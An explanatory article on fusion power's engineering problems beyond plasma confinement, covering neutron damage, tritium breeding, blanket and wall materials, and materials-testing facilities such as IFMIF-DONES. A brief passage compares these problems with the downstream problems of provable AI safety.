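# Fusion's engineering bottlenecks beyond plasma confinement, and whether provable AI safety has similar ones

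## What must a fusion plant do besides confine its plasma?

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. It powers the Sun, and physicists have hoped to generate electricity from it since the 1940s. The best-known difficulty is confinement. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed. In practice, this requires heating the fuel to well over 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. No solid container can hold it, so most designs use magnetic fields. The most common is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber with a strong electric current running through the plasma. The stellarator does not need this current, but its magnets have complicated, twisted shapes. Another approach uses lasers to crush small pellets of fuel.

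The public measure of progress is the gain Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel to heat it. The only machine to have passed Q = 1 is the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, which did so in 2022 (Shankland 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). Shankland writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company that expects its tokamak SPARC to be next. CFS is also designing a power plant, ARC, for the early 2030s. ARC's baseline design would produce 400 megawatts of electricity from about a gigawatt of heat, according to *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026). Nobody has yet run a reactor continuously or had energy left over to sell, according to Gibney's (2026) report for Nature, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*.

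### The reaction

Nearly all power plant designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nucleus of ordinary hydrogen is a single proton; deuterium has one neutron as well, and tritium has two. This pair fuses more readily than any other candidate fuel. The products are a helium nucleus and a free neutron:

D + T → ⁴He (3.5 MeV) + n (14.1 MeV)

Each fusion of deuterium and tritium releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), several million times the energy from burning a carbon atom. A gram of the mixture releases about as much heat as twelve tonnes of coal.

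Conservation of momentum determines how the two particles share the energy. They fly apart with equal and opposite momentum, so their kinetic energies are inversely proportional to their masses. Helium is four times as heavy as the neutron, so the neutron gets four-fifths of the 17.6 MeV, or 14.1 MeV.

Most of the plant's engineering follows from that division. The helium nucleus is charged, so the magnetic field holds it, and its 3.5 MeV helps keep the surrounding fuel hot. The neutron has no charge, so it leaves the plasma in a straight line at about a sixth of the speed of light. Even with perfect magnetic confinement, 80% of the fusion energy would leave the plasma this way, and it needs to, because it is most of the energy the plant would sell.

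### Outward from the plasma

The neutron first reaches the surface of the reactor chamber that faces the plasma, called the first wall. Designers mostly plan to armour it with tungsten, which melts at about 3,400 °C and erodes slowly. *Converting energy from fusion into useful forms* (Kovari, Harrington and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the wall takes around half a megawatt of heat per square metre directly from the plasma. The wall is thin and most neutrons pass through it, though some knock atoms out of place or turn them into other elements on the way. *Materials Science for the Fusion Industry*, a lecture for the UK Atomic Energy Authority (Dickinson-Lomas, 2026), gives the neutron flux at the wall as 5 × 10¹⁴ per square centimetre per second. That is fifty times her figure for the fuel cladding of a pressurised-water fission reactor, and each neutron has about seven times the energy.

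The breeding blanket, a layer containing lithium, sits behind the first wall and needs to be some 50 to 100 cm thick on the outer side of the ring. Each neutron collides repeatedly inside it and gives up its energy as heat, up to 10 megawatts per cubic metre. A coolant, which may be water, helium, a liquid metal or a molten salt, carries the heat away. Ideally, a lithium nucleus then captures the neutron and splits into helium and the tritium that the plant uses as fuel. Some neutrons are always lost, so blankets also contain beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons for each fast one that hits them. Reactions in the blanket also add energy, and Kovari and colleagues put the total heat at about 120% of what fusion alone supplies.

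ARC's blanket, which would be the first of its kind, is planned as a bath of FLiBe, a molten salt of lithium, beryllium and fluorine. *CFS Experimental Plans at LIBRTI to De-Risk the ARC Blanket* (Sorensen Barthel, 2026) describes its four jobs as breeding tritium, turning fusion energy into heat, cooling components and shielding what lies behind it.

The vacuum vessel and the shield come next, in an order that differs between designs. The vessel is the chamber that keeps air away from the plasma. The shield is dense material, such as tungsten carbide, that stops most of what the blanket lets through. Kovari and colleagues put the shield in front of the vessel to protect it. The original design study, *ARC* (2014), puts the vessel between the plasma and most of the blanket, so neutrons have to cross a structural wall before they can breed much tritium. A single-walled vessel could not provide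 both enough strength and enough tritium, so the designers switched to a double wall with salt flowing inside it.

Finally, the magnet coils are superconductors, which carry current without resistance only when they are very cold, in many designs at −269 °C. These coils sit close to the plasma. In the tokamak described in *Training and Upgrading Tokamak Power Plants with Remountable Superconducting Magnets* (2022), the layers in front of the coils total 1.24 m. *Cold stellarator coils that outlast power plant lifetime* (Parisi and Suh, 2026) gives 1.2 to 1.3 m as the usual space for the blanket and shield where a stellarator's coils are closest to the plasma.

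Magnet coils can tolerate very little of the neutron radiation that the blanket is meant to absorb. Europe's planned demonstration plant, DEMO, allows only 50 watts of nuclear heating per cubic metre of coil, about 200,000 times less than the peak in a blanket. The limit is low because the coils must be refrigerated. *Yinsen* (Cohen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026), a design for a small tokamak to power ships, assumes that removing each watt of heat at 20 degrees above absolute zero takes 50 watts of electricity, and colder coils need more. Fast neutrons also damage the superconductor.

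Thicker shielding greatly reduces the flux of fast neutrons reaching the magnet coils. The flux falls exponentially with depth x, as e^(−x/λ), and Parisi and Suh calculate λ = 5.2 cm for a shield made mostly of tungsten carbide, so every 12 cm cuts the flux tenfold. In their main design, they moved the closest coils 27 cm outward and filled the gap with shield, and the peak flux on the coils fell by a factor of about 130 in simulation. Adding shielding usually makes the machine larger. In ARIES-CS, an earlier stellarator design, an extra 10 cm between plasma and coils increased the major radius by 60 cm. Shielding can therefore protect the magnets, at least on paper, but it can't protect the first wall because nothing solid can stand between that wall and the plasma.

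The plant also needs an exhaust, called the divertor. Plasma leaks slowly out of the magnetic field, and the field lines at its edge steer the escaping particles, both helium "ash" and unburnt fuel, onto a small area of armoured plates. Pumps there remove the gas. Dickinson-Lomas lists a steady heat load of 10 megawatts per square metre for the divertor in DEMO, twenty times Kovari and colleagues' figure for direct heating of the first wall.

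### Why a confined plasma yields neither electricity nor fuel

A fusion machine that confines its plasma has a hot plasma and a stream of neutrons, but it does not yet produce any electricity. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, will not generate electricity because it is an experiment and has no turbine. The modules lining its chamber will slow the neutrons and pass up to 736 megawatts of heat to cooling water, according to ITER's *Blanket*, a page on the machine's components. Cooling towers will release that heat into the air.

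A power plant has to send that heat through a turbine, and it loses most of it there. One water-cooled design that Kovari and colleagues describe turns 5,300 megawatts of heat into 1,800 megawatts of electricity, of which 1,550 remain after the plant meets its own needs. A helium-cooled design with nearly the same net output uses 400 megawatts to pump the helium and another 430 to drive the current in the plasma.

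Losses like these put the Q = 1 milestone in proportion. Cohen and colleagues assume that a plant turns 40% of its fusion power P into electricity, and that the heating system delivers to the plasma 60% of the electricity it draws. The plant then generates 0.40 P, while the heating system consumes P/(0.60 Q). The two are equal when

Q = 1/(0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 4.2.

Below that value, the plant could not power its own heating, let alone its pumps and refrigerators. Cohen and colleagues consider a Q above 10 the minimum for commercial relevance.

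Direct conversion avoids the turbine by drawing electricity from charged particles without first making steam. In June 2026, the company Realta Fusion announced that its machine had lit a series of bulbs this way (Lobner, 2026, *First generation of electric power from a fusion machine reported*). But when the fuel is deuterium and tritium, charged particles carry only a fifth of the energy. Neutrons carry the rest, which only a blanket can collect.

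Fuel is the other thing a confined plasma lacks. Deuterium is plentiful in seawater. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of 12.3 years, so nature holds almost none. The amount a plant burns follows directly from the energy of the reaction:

- A gigawatt of fusion power, kept up for a year, is 10⁹ J/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ s = 3.15 × 10¹⁶ J.
- One reaction releases 17.6 MeV, or 2.82 × 10⁻¹² J, so the year takes 1.12 × 10²⁸ reactions.
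- Each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus, with a mass of 5.01 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, which makes 56 kg of tritium.

Sawan and Abdou (2005), in *Physics and Technology Conditions for Attaining Tritium Self-Sufficiency*, give 55.6 kg of tritium, the same figure to within rounding. ARC would burn less, roughly 50 kg in a year of uninterrupted running, or about 140 grams a day, because reactions in the blanket would supply part of its gigawatt of heat. Sawan and Abdou see no practical outside source of tritium for the machines that follow ITER. A plant will have to make at least one tritium nucleus for every one it burns, and better plasma confinement won't produce them.

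### Headline and downstream problems

Confinement is fusion's *headline problem*, the one by which the public judges a research programme. SPARC's builders, for example, advertise Q = 1 as their milestone. A *downstream problem* blocks the final goal only after the headline problem is solved. A wall that would wear out after two years at full power hardly matters while plasmas last only seconds or minutes.

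Cohen and colleagues suspect that the downstream step, from Q = 1 to reliable, affordable grid electricity, may prove larger than the step to Q = 1. They have a reason to say so, since they are promoting a ship engine that would avoid much of that step, but researchers without that interest describe a similar imbalance. Meschini and Moscheni (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Plasma and Tritium Fuel Cycle Through Matter Injection*, write that researchers have given each part of a magnetic fusion machine attention roughly in inverse proportion to its distance from the core plasma. Blankets, materials and remote maintenance are less mature as a result.

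For a plant that burns deuterium and tritium, the downstream problems that matter most are damage, fuel and repair.

The neutrons that carry most of the energy from fusion also damage the structure that absorbs it. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a compact tokamak must produce at least 5 megawatts of fusion power per square metre of blanket surface to pay for itself on the grid, and neutrons carry 4 of those megawatts. ITER and related facilities will test materials up to a total dose of about 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre, which the compact plant would exceed in four weeks. Yinsen's plasma could deliver more than 0.7 megawatts per square metre, but the plant would run at that level so that its vessel can last twenty years.

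A fusion plant must make its own tritium fuel. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can be used to make another tritium nucleus. The blanket around the plasma must make more tritium than the plasma burns, because some decays or gets trapped in the machinery before it can be used. The review *Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle* concludes that a demonstration plant could not meet its tritium requirements with present physics and technology.

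**Repair.** Neutrons make the inner parts of the machine radioactive, so remote machinery has to replace them when they wear out. Cohen and colleagues compare replacing a blanket and vessel to "open-heart surgery", and doubt that anyone will have a true practice device before the first commercial plant. Slow repairs also worsen the fuel problem, because stored tritium decays while the plant is idle and breeds no more. In the review's simulations, a plant available to run less than 10% of the time can never supply its own tritium.

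Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* describes technology companies signing power contracts with fusion firms years before any commercial machine has delivered electricity. For plants that burn tritium, delivery dates depend on walls, blankets and repair machinery as well as on Q.

Finding the proofs is the best-known problem in proving AI systems safe, as confining the plasma is in fusion. Even if proofs became easy to find, a guarantee would still depend on an accurate mathematical description of the world in which the system acts and a correct statement of which effects are acceptable. Researchers might reasonably ask what problems would remain once they had the proofs, as fusion engineers do about the wall and the blanket.

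## What do fusion neutrons do to the materials around the plasma?

The collisions that turn a fusion neutron's energy into heat also damage the wall and the blanket. Over months and years, the metal hardens, swells and accumulates helium.

### From one collision to a brittle metal

The atoms of a metal form a regular lattice inside small crystals called grains. A neutron that hits an iron nucleus head-on passes on about 7% of its energy, because iron is 56 times as heavy. That is about 1 MeV from a fusion neutron and 0.14 MeV from a 2 MeV neutron, which is typical of fission. Knocking an iron atom out of place takes only about 40 electronvolts, so the struck atom displaces others, and these displace more. According to Kemp's *Introduction to fusion power plant materials*, this collision cascade leaves a core full of empty sites (vacancies), surrounded by a cloud of displaced atoms wedged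 between their neighbours (interstitials). In simulations, this pattern forms within ten trillionths of a second.

Engineers state the radiation dose in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times neutron collisions have knocked each atom from its place. They have to calculate this number, since nobody can count it. By the standard formula, an atom that loses an energy T in collisions with other atoms displaces

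N = 0.8 T / (2 E_d)

of them, where E_d is the energy needed to displace one. In iron, 100,000 electronvolts displace 1,000 atoms. Most interstitials fall back into vacancies almost immediately. After 20 dpa, each atom has moved 20 times on average, but nearly all of them sit in the lattice again, and only the few surviving defects change the metal.

The dpa figure is therefore a rough guide to damage, and it also depends on the nuclear data used to calculate it. *Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials* (Gilbert, Dudarev and colleagues, 2013) used newer data to recalculate the dose for tungsten in the wall of one DEMO design, and the estimate rose from 4.5 to 14.5 dpa per year at full power.

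Surviving vacancies and interstitials wander through the metal and collect in clusters. Clustered interstitials can form an extra disc of atoms whose edge is a ring-shaped fault, a dislocation loop. A metal bends when line-shaped faults (dislocations) slide through its grains, and the loops obstruct them. Kemp gives the resulting increase in yield stress, the stress at which the metal starts to bend permanently:

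Δσ = α M μ b √(N d)

N is the number of loops per unit volume, and d is their size. μ is the metal's shear stiffness, and b is the distance by which one passing dislocation shifts the atoms. M and α are numerical factors for grain orientation and obstacle strength, respectively. Hardening grows with the square root of N, so four times as many loops only double it.

Hardening makes steel brittle. The steels planned for fusion crack when cold and bend when warm, with the change occurring around the ductile-to-brittle transition temperature. Radiation raises the stress needed to bend the steel but not the stress needed to crack it, so the steel must be warmer to bend instead of cracking. According to Kemp, each megapascal of hardening below 400 °C raises the transition temperature by 0.33 to 0.7 °C.

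Vacancies can also gather into cavities, which make the metal swell. Some cavities are bubbles, which need helium pressure to stay open, while others are voids that grow without it. Under a steady load, irradiated metal also creeps, stretching slowly and permanently at temperatures where it would normally hold its shape. Loops tend to form on planes at right angles to the load, so the metal lengthens in the direction of the load. In fusion steels the stretch is small, about 0.5% after 100 dpa at 100 megapascals, but a tightened bolt may keep only a tenth of its tension after 10 dpa.

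Dickinson-Lomas lists the temperatures and doses at which each effect appears. She gives the temperatures as fractions of the melting point, measured from absolute zero, and the third column converts them for pure iron.

| Effect | Fraction of melting point | In iron | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening and embrittlement | below 0.4 | below 450 °C | above 0.1 dpa |
| Irradiation creep | below 0.45 | below 540 °C | above 10 dpa |
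| Swelling from voids | 0.3 to 0.6 | 270 to 810 °C | above 10 dpa |
| Migration of alloying elements, new phases | 0.3 to 0.6 | 270 to 810 °C | above 10 dpa |
| Helium embrittlement when hot | above 0.5 | above 630 °C | above 10 dpa |

The ranges overlap, so no temperature avoids every effect. Hardening also starts at a hundredth of the dose that the others need.

### Why fusion neutrons make so much helium

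Neutrons can change one element into another, which physicists call transmutation. In steel, the most harmful reaction turns iron into chromium and helium:

n + ⁵⁶Fe → ⁵³Cr + ⁴He

Gilbert and colleagues give its threshold as about 3.7 MeV. Most neutrons in a fission reactor have less energy than that, but a neutron leaving a fusion plasma has nearly four times the threshold energy.

Gilbert and Sublet (2016), in *Scoping of material response under DEMO neutron irradiation*, calculated that in a year at full power, iron in DEMO's first wall would gain about 100 helium atoms per million atoms, compared with one or fewer in each of three fission reactors. Displacement rates differ much less. Cohen-Tanugi, Stapelberg and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Research & Design Strategies for Fusion Energy Materials*, put those of fusion and fast fission reactors well within the same order of magnitude.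 Steel in the wall of a fusion plant would therefore gain about 10 parts per million of helium for every displacement per atom (dpa), compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for the same steel in a fission test reactor.

Steels rich in nickel are an exception because they produce plenty of helium in fission reactors too. Nickel-58 can capture a slow neutron and become nickel-59, which captures another and splits into iron and helium. Fusion designers avoid nickel near the plasma because it also forms long-lived radioactive isotopes.

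Fusion neutrons produce about five times as much hydrogen as helium in iron. Helium does more lasting harm because it barely dissolves in steel, doesn't react with anything, and accumulates in cracks and at the boundaries between grains. Only the innermost components build up much helium. Gilbert and colleagues calculate that after three years at full power, its concentration in iron would be around 400 parts per million in the first wall and barely 1 in the plate behind the blanket.

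They also estimated how much helium a grain boundary can hold before it fails. Each helium atom squeezed into the boundary adds an energy E. Splitting the boundary creates two new surfaces, each with an energy ε per unit area. The grains can come apart once the helium has stored as much energy as the split requires:

E ν ≈ 2 ε

where ν is the number of helium atoms per unit area of boundary. For iron, E is 2.77 electronvolts and ν comes to 1.08 × 10¹⁵ per square centimetre. If all the helium made inside a grain reaches its boundary, the corresponding concentration in the metal as a whole is

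G = 3 ν / (a n)

for grains of size a in a metal with n atoms per unit volume. With grains half a micrometre across, G is about 765 parts per million, and the first wall would reach it after six years at full power. An earlier version of the model also charged each helium atom for the energy of making a vacancy to sit in. It gave 488 parts per million and four years. Since boundaries and irradiated metal already contain such gaps, the later figure is the more realistic.

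Both numbers are only rough estimates of lifetime. EUROFER97, the main European fusion steel, can have grains of about 5 micrometres, ten times the assumed size. The formula would then put the limit at about 77 parts per million, or seven months of operation. But the model leaves out the defects inside a large grain, which trap much of the helium before it reaches the boundary. The model still shows that helium could become a problem within the 5 to 10 years that designers want components to last.

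Experimental results differ on how much helium it takes to harden steel. *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials for a near-term DEMO* (2014), a European assessment, cites implantation tests in which steel hardened further once it held more than about 500 parts per million of helium. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee later irradiated two versions of one steel, one containing nickel-58, which produces helium, and one containing nickel-60, which produces hardly any. The nickel-58 version hardened by up to 160 megapascals more than the other at only 228 parts per million of helium, though its ductility changed little.

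### Reduced-activation steels

The blanket's structure will most likely be made of reduced-activation steel. Metallurgists replace the molybdenum and niobium in this steel with tungsten and tantalum so that its radioactivity fades within about a century. Even traces of the replaced elements can rule out shallow burial, for which Kemp's limits are 31 to 37 parts per million of molybdenum by weight and 2.4 to 3.5 of niobium. A sample from the third industrial batch of EUROFER97, a reduced-activation steel, met the molybdenum limit with 21 parts per million. The analysis showed only that niobium was below 4 parts per million, which was not precise enough to tell whether the sample met that limit too.

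These steels work between roughly 350 and 550 °C. Below that range, irradiation makes them brittle, and above it they creep too fast even without neutrons.

The newest measurements cover both ends of the temperature range. *Tensile and Charpy impact properties of EUROFER97-3 and three RAFM steels* (Chakin, Bonnekoh and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests on that third batch of EUROFER97 and three similar steels. The team kept samples in BOR-60, a Russian fast reactor, for well over a year at either 330 or 540 °C, until the dose reached 19 to 24 dpa. They then pulled some samples apart and broke others with a pendulum to measure how much energy the steel absorbs.

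At 330 °C, the yield stress of all the steels rose by 400 to 500 megapascals. The samples stretched evenly by less than 1% before they began to thin at one point, and by 2 to 10% in total before breaking. At 540 °C the yield stress hardly changed in most of the steels, and none hardened by more than 150 megapascals. The transition temperature of EUROFER97 given the gentler of two heat treatments rose only from −121 to −90 °C. Chakin and colleagues think the higher temperature lets defects heal as fast as they form, but they had not yet examined the samples under an electron microscope.

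In *Tensile properties of EUROFER97-3 after neutron irradiation* (2025), the same group compared its results with older ones and found that hardening at 330 °C levels off, with no further increase between 20 and 70 dpa. The transition temperature may keep rising, however. Chakin and colleagues expect it to be between 50 and 150 °C in samples now being irradiated to 40 dpa. A wall in that condition would be tough when hot but brittle whenever the plant cooled down.

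A blanket cooled by pressurised water would run at about 280 to 350 °C, mostly below the safe window. In *Technological aspects in blanket design*, Rieth, Simondon and colleagues therefore doubt that EUROFER97 is suitable for DEMO's first blanket if water cools it. Periodic heating might help, since four hours at 550 °C partly restored the toughness of one EUROFER97 variant in the BOR-60 tests. But according to the 2014 European assessment, such a cycle would be hard to carry out in a real machine. Nobody knows whether damage would build up from one cycle to the next.

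The hot end of the window looks better, but the samples tested there contained almost no helium. They gained 0.5 parts per million per dpa, which gave them at most about 10 parts per million by 20 dpa, whereas a fusion wall would have 200. Swelling is also uncertain in the middle of the window, between about 400 and 500 °C, where neutron irradiation data for the best-studied steels stop at around 50 dpa.

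### Oxide-strengthened steels

Metallurgists can raise the steel's maximum operating temperature by milling steel powder with yttrium oxide, which leaves particles a few nanometres across throughout the metal. The particles block dislocations, so the steel resists creep, and developers hope to run it at 600 to 650 °C. The particles also help vacancies and interstitials meet and cancel out, and they trap helium inside the grains, away from the grain boundaries.

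The helium trapping works in at least one alloy. Researchers exposed MA957, a steel with 14% chromium, to an accelerator-driven neutron source, which produced up to 20 dpa of damage and 1,750 parts per million of helium in the steel. Its fractures were still ductile, while those of ordinary steels with 9% chromium were brittle. MA957 has also received more than 100 dpa in fission reactors at 412 °C and above, and it swells much less than conventional steel.

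Oxide-strengthened steels, however, have poor toughness. Even before irradiation, their transition temperature is often as high as that of irradiated EUROFER97. After about 40 dpa, MA957's had risen by some 350 °C, compared with 200 to 225 °C for reduced-activation steels at similar doses. Alloys with 12% chromium or more harden at temperatures up to 500 °C because radiation makes the chromium separate into brittle clusters. The oxide particles are not always stable either. In an oxide-strengthened version of EUROFER97, 16 dpa turned them glassy and opened cavities inside them. Dickinson-Lomas rates the technology as immature, and much of the remaining work is to make these steels tougher without losing their resistance to creep.

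### Tungsten

Tungsten, the planned armour for the first wall, is also the leading choice for the divertor, partly because it retains little tritium. *Plasma-facing materials for fusion energy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how fusion machines moved from metal to carbon and beryllium, then back to metal when carbon trapped too much tritium and beryllium eroded too fast. In 2023, ITER replaced beryllium with tungsten in its plans.

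Unirradiated tungsten is brittle below about 300 °C, though the figure depends strongly on how the manufacturer rolled the metal, and Dickinson-Lomas gives more than 700 °C. At around 1,200 °C the grains regrow and the metal loses toughness. Irradiation narrows the range between these limits by raising the lower one. Abernethy bent irradiated samples at different speeds and found that the temperature at which tungsten changes from brittle to ductile had risen by 400 to 500 °C. Tungsten with an initial transition at 300 °C would then have to stay above 700 or 800 °C to remain ductile, which is too hot for the copper alloys that carry heat away from it.

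The doses in these experiments are small. *Effect of high-temperature neutron irradiation on fracture toughness of ITER-specification tungsten* reports that samples irradiated at 600 °C, to at most 0.67 dpa, became less resistant to cracking as the dose rose. *Microstructural analysis and mechanical implications of neutron-irradiated ITER-grade tungsten* covers doses up to about 1 dpa and describes loops and tiny voids, which were fewer but larger at 1,000 °C than at 600 °C. *Decoupling Strain-Rate Sensitivity and Deformation Length Scale Effects in Neutron-Irradiated Tungsten* (2026) gives a dose of 1.67 dpa for single crystals that spent 208 full-power days in a Dutch reactor at 900 °C. Gilbert and colleagues calculate 14.5 dpa a year for DEMO, a rate at which the first wall would accumulate 1.67 dpa in six weeks.

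Helium from transmutation is a minor concern in tungsten, at about 4 parts per million a year. Rhenium matters more, because it can form hard, brittle particles with osmium. Gilbert and colleagues calculate that rhenium would make up about 2% of the atoms in first-wall tungsten after three years at full power, and less than 1% in the divertor. Dickinson-Lomas quotes much higher figures of 18% rhenium and 3% osmium after 50 dpa, a dose the wall would reach in about three and a half years according to Gilbert and colleagues' calculation.

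Self-shielding may explain part of the difference. Tungsten's outer layers absorb many of the slower neutrons, which make rhenium most readily, and Gilbert and colleagues corrected their figures for this. An unshielded sample in a fission reactor can therefore end up with more rhenium for its dose than it would in fusion. The team that measured resistance to cracking put its samples inside a fuel channel, where fast neutrons are plentiful, to keep the amount of rhenium close to that expected in fusion.

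### Silicon carbide composites

Silicon carbide is a ceramic that could run much hotter than steel. The temperatures of interest are roughly 300 to 1,000 °C. A solid block of it would shatter, so manufacturers reinforce it with silicon carbide fibres, which slow the growth of cracks. The material also has low long-term radioactivity.

Early high-dose results for silicon carbide (SiC) composites were encouraging. *SiC Composites*, an Oak Ridge report, found no loss of strength after 40 dpa at 800 °C. *Effects of high-dose neutron irradiation at light-water reactor relevant temperature* reported that bending strength held up to 30 dpa near 330 °C. But *Mechanical property degradation of high crystalline SiC fiber–reinforced SiC matrix composite* reported that strength declined significantly at about 100 dpa, at both 319 and 629 °C.

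The thermal conductivity of silicon carbide composites drops significantly with dose, according to a report from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The Oak Ridge work suggests that most of the loss comes within the first few dpa. A wall that conducts heat poorly develops larger temperature differences and stresses. Fusion neutrons would also produce considerably more helium in silicon carbide than in iron, and the fission tests again did not reproduce this. Manufacturers also cannot yet make the composites in the complicated shapes that a blanket needs.

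### How long would a steel wall last?

Under Kemp's conditions for a DEMO-like plant, a total neutron load of 10 megawatt-years per square metre gives the steel about 120 dpa and 1,200 parts per million of helium, or 12 dpa per megawatt-year per square metre. Suppose that neutrons deliver 2 megawatts per square metre to the wall and that the plant runs at full power 70% of the time.

- Each calendar year brings 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 megawatt-years per square metre.
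- The steel receives 1.4 × 12 ≈ 17 dpa a year and gains about 170 parts per million of helium.
- It reaches 20 dpa after some 14 months and 50 dpa after three years.

European planners target 20 dpa for DEMO's first blanket and 40 to 50 dpa for the second. ITER's steel will receive only about 3 dpa in its whole life, which this wall would receive in two months. Cohen and colleagues think the grid would require a compact tokamak with 4 megawatts of neutrons per square metre, which would halve both lifetimes.

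The assumed damage rate equals 24 dpa per year of continuous operation, which is within the range of 15 to 50 that Cohen-Tanugi and colleagues give for the innermost materials. Li and colleagues mention about 200 dpa in a single year, but this looks like a lifetime total, since Kemp quotes the same number for five years of service.

The limits of 20 and 50 dpa are not known failure points for steel. A wall at 540 °C might outlast them if helium does little harm at that temperature, while one at 330 °C would be brittle well before 20 dpa. By 50 dpa the steel would hold about 500 parts per million of helium, the level above which the European assessment reports extra hardening. Testing this in advance would require a source of fusion-like neutrons. Advanced Materials & Processes (2025), an American engineering magazine, predicts that materials already approved for nuclear use would last no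 more than a few years in a commercial fusion plant. Operators would then have to use remote machinery to replace the inner wall many times over the plant's life.

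## How can materials be tested before a fusion plant exists?

Engineers normally approve a material after testing it under the conditions it will meet in service. The wall of a fusion plant would face intense 14 MeV neutrons, heat from the plasma, a strong magnetic field and a flowing coolant, all at once and for years. Only a working fusion plant would produce these conditions together, but designers need the test results before they can build one.

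No facility fully reproduces this environment, according to the *UK Fusion Materials Roadmap 2.0* (2025) from the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA). UKAEA concludes that fusion materials can't follow the traditional route to approval. Researchers instead reproduce a few of the conditions at a time and use computer models to extrapolate to the rest.

### Substitutes for fusion neutrons

Most of the evidence on irradiated steel comes from fission test reactors. They can hold samples large enough for ordinary mechanical tests, and the best displace atoms about as fast as a fusion plant would. Their main drawback is that steel gains at most a twentieth of the helium it would gain in a fusion wall for the same dose.

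Metallurgists can add some of the missing helium by putting boron or nickel in the steel. Boron-10 captures a slow neutron and splits into helium and lithium. But boron barely dissolves in steel and tends to gather at grain boundaries, so the helium forms there instead of evenly through the metal. Boron-10 also burns up quickly, so most of the helium forms before most of the damage. Nickel spreads more evenly, but it changes how the steel hardens under irradiation, even without helium. Oak Ridge avoided that problem by comparing two nickel isotopes, which behave alike chemically, but the doped steel is still not the alloy a plant would use.

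An ion beam can displace as many atoms in days as a reactor does in years, and low-energy ions do so without making the samples radioactive, according to *HEP High Power Targetry Roadmap* (2025), a workshop report on targets for particle accelerators. Heavy ions make no helium or hydrogen by transmutation, but a second and third beam can implant both gases at any chosen ratio. However, ions of a few MeV stop within a few micrometres of the surface, about the width of one grain of EUROFER97. The damage also arrives so fast that defects have less time to move and heal. Ion beams are useful for comparing alloys and checking models, but the damaged layer is too thin for measuring the toughness of a welded plate.

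In a spallation source, high-energy protons hit a heavy metal and knock neutrons out of its nuclei. Królas, Ibarra and colleagues (2024), in *IFMIF-DONES*, note that these neutrons have a significantly different energy spectrum from fusion neutrons. Some have energies far above 14 MeV, and protons also hit samples near the target, so the samples gain too much helium. For example, the oxide-strengthened steel MA957 gained almost 90 parts per million of helium per dpa in a source of this kind, about nine times the fusion ratio.

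Fusion conditions therefore fall between those in fission reactors and spallation sources. A steel that survives both is promising, but researchers still have to interpolate between the two, and the interaction between helium and other radiation damage may not vary smoothly.

### How IFMIF-DONES would make fusion-like neutrons

IFMIF-DONES, under construction at Escúzar near Granada, Spain, is meant to come much closer to a fusion plant's neutron spectrum. The name stands for International Fusion Materials Irradiation Facility – DEMO Oriented Neutron Source. Its accelerator would fire deuterons (deuterium nuclei) into liquid lithium at 40 MeV.

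A deuteron is a proton and a neutron bound by only 2.2 MeV. When it grazes a lithium nucleus, the collision can strip away the proton, while the neutron continues with roughly half the deuteron's energy. Many deuterons slow down in the lithium before this happens, and the neutron energies form a broad peak around 14 MeV.

The match is not exact, because some of the neutrons would have more energy than any that would hit the wall of a fusion plant. *Overview of IFMIF/EVEDA project and DONES Programme* (Ibarra and Hasegawa, 2025) gives a spectrum that extends to 55 MeV, since some reactions between deuterons and lithium release another 15 MeV. However, operators could change the ratio of helium produced to atoms displaced by adjusting the beam energy.

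The beam current is 125 milliamperes, so the power is

40 × 10⁶ V × 0.125 A = 5 × 10⁶ W, or 5 megawatts.

The beam would land on an area of about 20 by 5 cm, a load of 500 megawatts per square metre, which is fifty times the steady load on DEMO's divertor. A solid target would not survive that, so the target is a curtain of flowing lithium. The lithium flows at 100 litres per second and carries the heat away while warming by only about 25 °C on average.

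The samples sit directly behind the curtain in a container called the high flux test module. Sodium fills the gaps around them and spreads the heat, while helium gas cools the capsules from outside. The neutron flux there would reach about 10¹⁵ per square centimetre per second, twice the figure that Dickinson-Lomas gives for the wall of a fusion plant. Królas and colleagues list two design targets:

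| Dose in iron | Time | Volume for samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dpa | 2.5 years | 300 cm³ |
| 50 dpa | 3.5 years | 100 cm³ |

These volumes are small; a 300 cm³ cube is less than 7 cm on each side, and a 100 cm³ cube less than 5 cm. Researchers will have to use miniature samples, hundreds of them for EUROFER and similar steels alone, according to ITER's *Breaking ground at IFMIF-DONES*. A crack behaves differently in a tiny sample than in a thick plate, so UKAEA wants tests on large specimens to confirm that the small ones give accurate results.

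IFMIF-DONES would age steel no faster than a power plant, whose wall could also reach 50 displacements per atom (dpa) in about three years. Ibarra and Hasegawa give a similar rate for DEMO, 20 dpa per year at full power. Designers can therefore learn of problems from the facility in time only if it opens years before the plant does.

It also leaves out the plasma and the magnetic field. Space behind the main samples could hold small sections of breeding blanket or tests of creep and corrosion during irradiation, but not a full-size component. UKAEA calls the worldwide lack of facilities that combine irradiation with other fusion conditions a major gap.

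### From the first IFMIF design to a building site

The original IFMIF design had two 125-milliampere beams aimed at the same lithium target. IFMIF-DONES keeps one, which is enough for DEMO's lower doses but leaves less room for highly irradiated samples. Europe and Japan began preparing the technology in 2007 under a wider agreement that accompanies ITER. They finished an engineering design in 2013 and built three prototypes: a test module in Karlsruhe, a lithium loop in Oarai and an accelerator in Rokkasho.

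Tests with the lithium loop showed about ten years ago that the curtain flows stably. The main open question is how to keep the lithium pure. A one-tenth-scale purification loop is running in Japan, and Ibarra and Hasegawa expected a full-scale one to start in Europe in 2026.

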